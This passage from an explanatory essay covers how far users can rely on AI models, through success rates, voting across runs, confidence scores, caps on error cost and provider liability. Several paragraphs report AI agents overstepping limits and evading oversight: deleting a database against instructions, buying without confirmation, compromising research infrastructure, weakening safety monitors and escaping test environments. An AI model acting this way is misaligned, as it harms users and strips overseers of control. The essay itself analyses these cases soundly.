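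A track record has to cover the kind of task being delegated. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October, AI agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks OpenAI's researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing code to run models for users. A manager who used one overall rate to plan both jobs would assign too many people to the monitoring and too few to the code.

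Success rates also go out of date. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the 46% rate was 23% in March, and that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the increase may not be due only to greater capability. Whatever the cause, a forecast for October based on March's rate would have been far too low.

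These figures are also harder to interpret than a benchmark score. The other 54% of tasks were not necessarily failures, because people may have helped agents finish some of them. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each task in that report had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. For example, if 20 outcomes in 100 are uncertain and 40 of the other 80 are successes, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

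Independent graders can avoid some of these problems. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8.

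Even a low success rate can justify trying the model first if checking its work is cheap. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, and running the model and judging its work costs $5. If the model succeeds 15.8% of the time, trying it first saves an average of 0.158 × $200 − $5, or about $27 per project. If judging the work takes an expert an hour and costs more than $32, the saving disappears.

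A known failure rate doesn't help a customer with a single request, and it can mislead a company if failures come in clusters. The forecast of 80 to 120 failures assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. If an update breaks every gift-card refund, all those requests fail in the same week, perhaps when the shop has the fewest staff to correct them. Monthly tests of a fixed set of requests would reveal some of these changes, but only after they had begun to do damage.

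Measured error rates give the least support for relying on a model where errors are most severe, because severe errors must be very rare and it takes many runs to show that they are. A tester needs about 300,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure happens less than once in 100,000 runs. Few businesses can run that many realistic tests before the model changes.

### Agreement across runs and rewordings

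When there is no record of which answers were right, a user can run the same request several times and accept the most common answer. Suppose each run is either right or wrong, with an independent chance p of being right. The majority of five runs is right if at least three are, which happens with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Chance that one run is right | Chance that the majority of five is right |
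|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

Voting helps most where the model is already accurate. The refund model approves the kettle claim in 60% of runs, so a majority vote of five runs would still be wrong about one time in three. The shop would need about 130 runs for the majority to be right 99% of the time. When the model is right in less than 50% of runs, voting makes errors more likely because it selects the model's usual mistake.

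The arithmetic applies to each task separately, so an average success rate of 90% does not guarantee an improvement to 99%. The result depends on whether the errors vary between runs or recur on the same tasks. The costs below assume, as before, that each error costs $100, and they leave out the price of the extra runs:

| How a 10% error rate arises | Right after a vote of five | Error cost per task |
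|---|---|---|
| Every task fails in a random 10% of runs | 99.1% | $0.86 |
| 5% of tasks always fail, and the rest fail in about 5% of runs | 94.9% | $5.13 |
| 10% of tasks always fail | 90% | $10 |

Voting across runs can correct errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that all the runs share. A list of known failures works best on the shared errors and can't cover the varying ones. A shop can use both by sending gift card cases, a known failure, to its staff and taking a vote on everything else.

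Once voting has removed most of the random errors, agreement between runs is a poor way to spot the errors that remain. In the middle row of the table, all five runs are wrong together in about 97% of the cases where the vote is wrong. A manager who treats a unanimous vote as especially safe will miss nearly all of those errors. Many of ChatGPT's errors on the business hypotheses seem to have been repeated across runs in this way, since its answers were mostly consistent but it rarely rejected an unsupported hypothesis.

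Rewording a request is a stricter test than repeating it, because repeating the same sentence can't reveal whether the answer depends on the phrasing. The reliance certificate proposed by Vardi and Sedoc uses both tests for this reason. Neither test can detect an error that the model makes however the request is worded, such as getting the length of a returns period wrong. Asking a different model may help, though accurate models tend to make the same mistakes.

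Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If two runs produce opposite decisions on the same claim under a policy with one right answer, at least one is wrong. The shop can send the claim to a person without knowing which, but it has to do so before the model pays anything out.

Much office work can't be settled by a vote among outputs. Five research plans or five chart designs will all differ, and the differences don't show which is acceptable. An editor might compare particular claims across five reports, but that is a form of checking and takes similar effort.

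### The model's stated confidence

A model's stated confidence could help find errors with fewer runs, because a single run produces both the answer and the warning. To do this, the confidence must distinguish right answers from wrong ones, not just be well calibrated. If it does, it remains a ground for reliance even when the model behaves erratically, since a model that refuses a valid claim on one run could at least attach low confidence to the refusal.

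The cost example shows how well confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones for a shop to save money by checking only some answers. Suppose the shop checks only the 30% of answers with the lowest confidence, and these contain 80% of the errors. On average, per task, the checks cost $1.50, redoing the failures they find costs $1.60, and missed errors cost $2. The total is $5.10, less than the $7 for checking everything. If confidence is no better than chance, the checked answers contain only 30% of the errors and the total rises to $9.10. The low-confidence group must contain more than 56% of the errors for this approach to cost less than checking everything.

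Most of the models in the Princeton airline tests would not meet this requirement. Some newer models' confidence better separates their successes from their failures, so a blanket rule against using confidence would also be wrong.

A shop can measure what share of the errors fall in the low-confidence group by recording the model's confidence and the outcome for every task it checks. With a 10% error rate, 300 checked tasks contain about 30 errors. If 24 of those are in the low-confidence group, the measured share is 80%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is enough to conclude that the group contains more than 56% of the errors. The shop would have to repeat the test after an update, because the same confidence scores may correspond to different error rates in the new version.

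Even a well-tested confidence score misses some failures, because a model may be wrong about what it is reporting on. In its mistake over the token budget, for example, GPT-6 Astra saw that answers were missing but misunderstood why, so it treated the strongest evidence of a faulty setup as a finding. A confidence rating based on the same misunderstanding would probably have been high.

### Limits on what an error can cost

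A user can also rely on a model because its errors can't do much harm, however often or unpredictably they occur. For example, the shop might cap automatic refunds at $60 and send larger ones to its staff. If that keeps the cost of each error below $70, unchecked use is cheaper under the earlier assumptions. Other limits include a delay before payments leave the account, backups that the model can't reach, and mandatory human approval for any deletion.

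In principle, a limit on the size of errors is the ground for reliance that depends least on the model, because the shop doesn't have to know when the next error will come. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents for a similar reason. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output before it takes effect, but may be unacceptable if its output is the final action.

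Even when the loss from each error is capped, the total grows with the number of errors. At a failure rate of 10% and an average cost of $60 per error, 1,000 refunds would lose the shop $6,000. Customers can also exploit an erratic model by asking repeatedly. If it wrongly approves an invalid claim in 10% of runs, a customer who submits the claim ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one approval. A perfectly consistent model would give the same answer every time. The shop can keep customers from benefiting from repeated attempts by storing its first decision on each order, or by limiting how often a customer can ask.

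Limits also fail when they exist only as instructions to the model. Rabanser and colleagues cite two cases from 2025. Replit's coding assistant deleted a working database despite instructions that forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the user's required confirmation. A database account with no permission to delete, or a payment card that requires the owner's approval, would have been a stronger barrier than an instruction in the prompt.

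Software barriers can also fail if the agent is skilled enough to get around them or has permission to change them. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down the service that ran isolated training environments, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed on October 20 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

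Competence therefore affects this ground in the opposite direction from the others. A more skilled model makes fewer ordinary errors, but it is also better at getting past a limit when it pursues a task in an unexpected way. The refund cap is reasonably safe because the model can only propose an amount and a separate payment system enforces the cap. An agent that maintains the payment system's own code would need a limit somewhere it can't edit.

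Some losses have no useful upper limit. A hospital can't put a price on a fatal dose the way a shop can on a wrong refund, or undo it by restoring a backup. Safety engineers in other industries set explicit targets for such failures. Rabanser and colleagues mention the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody could show by repeated testing that a language model's error rate is that low, so it is safer not to give the model the power to take the action at all.

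### A provider's accountability

The last ground is the expectation of compensation, which has little to do with how the model behaves. A customer may act on a chatbot's answer because the company that runs it will have to compensate them for any loss. Bank customers rely on cash machines in much the same way, without knowing how often the machines miscount. This ground holds only if the customer can identify the company, a court or regulator will enforce the company's duty, there is a record of the answer, and money can repair the loss.

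A tribunal in British Columbia enforced such a duty in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, so Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the refund afterwards. The airline refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

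Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this would make the chatbot responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one page of the site over another. The tribunal awarded about C$812, including interest and fees. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2024 American Bar Association article whose title includes the general lesson that companies "remain liable for information provided by AI chatbot".

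The decision didn't depend on how the chatbot worked, which suggests that a company could not avoid liability by arguing that its model is erratic. As a small-claims ruling, it doesn't bind other courts, so it is better evidence of how a judge may reason than of what the law requires elsewhere. The chatbot also gave its answer just before ChatGPT's release and belonged to a simpler generation of software.

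Erratic behavior makes it harder to prove a claim about what a model told a customer. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation. A customer without one could ask the same question again, but a model that varies between runs might now give the correct answer, and the company could say that it always had. Accountability for an erratic system therefore depends on records of what it told each person, kept by someone other than the company if possible.

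Liability also gives a company less reason to check its model's answers than the size of the losses would suggest. In the cost example, suppose the customer bears the $100 loss from each error unless they claim it back. Checking everything still costs the shop $7 per task, and unchecked use costs it less unless at least 70% of the affected customers recover their money. Moffatt spent more than a year pursuing a few hundred dollars, which most people will not do. A regulator that can act for many customers at once changes this calculation. EconoTimes reported in November that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped from testing environments, and that the state is seeking a court order requiring safeguards.

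Outside evaluators can hold a company to account before anyone suffers a loss, if they can see the evidence and publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that they may be able to publish only part of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. The assessment did not cover the reliability of a product, but a report that did could be redacted in the same way, and users would then have to rely on METR's judgment without being able to check it against the evidence.

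Accountability works better for wrong promises than for wrong refusals. If the refund model promises a customer money, she can hold the shop to its word, so she has good reason to act on the promise even if another run would have refused. When the model wrongly refuses a refund, the customer has no broken promise to complain about, and she won't know she has a claim unless she reads the policy or hears that a neighbor got a refund for the same kettle.
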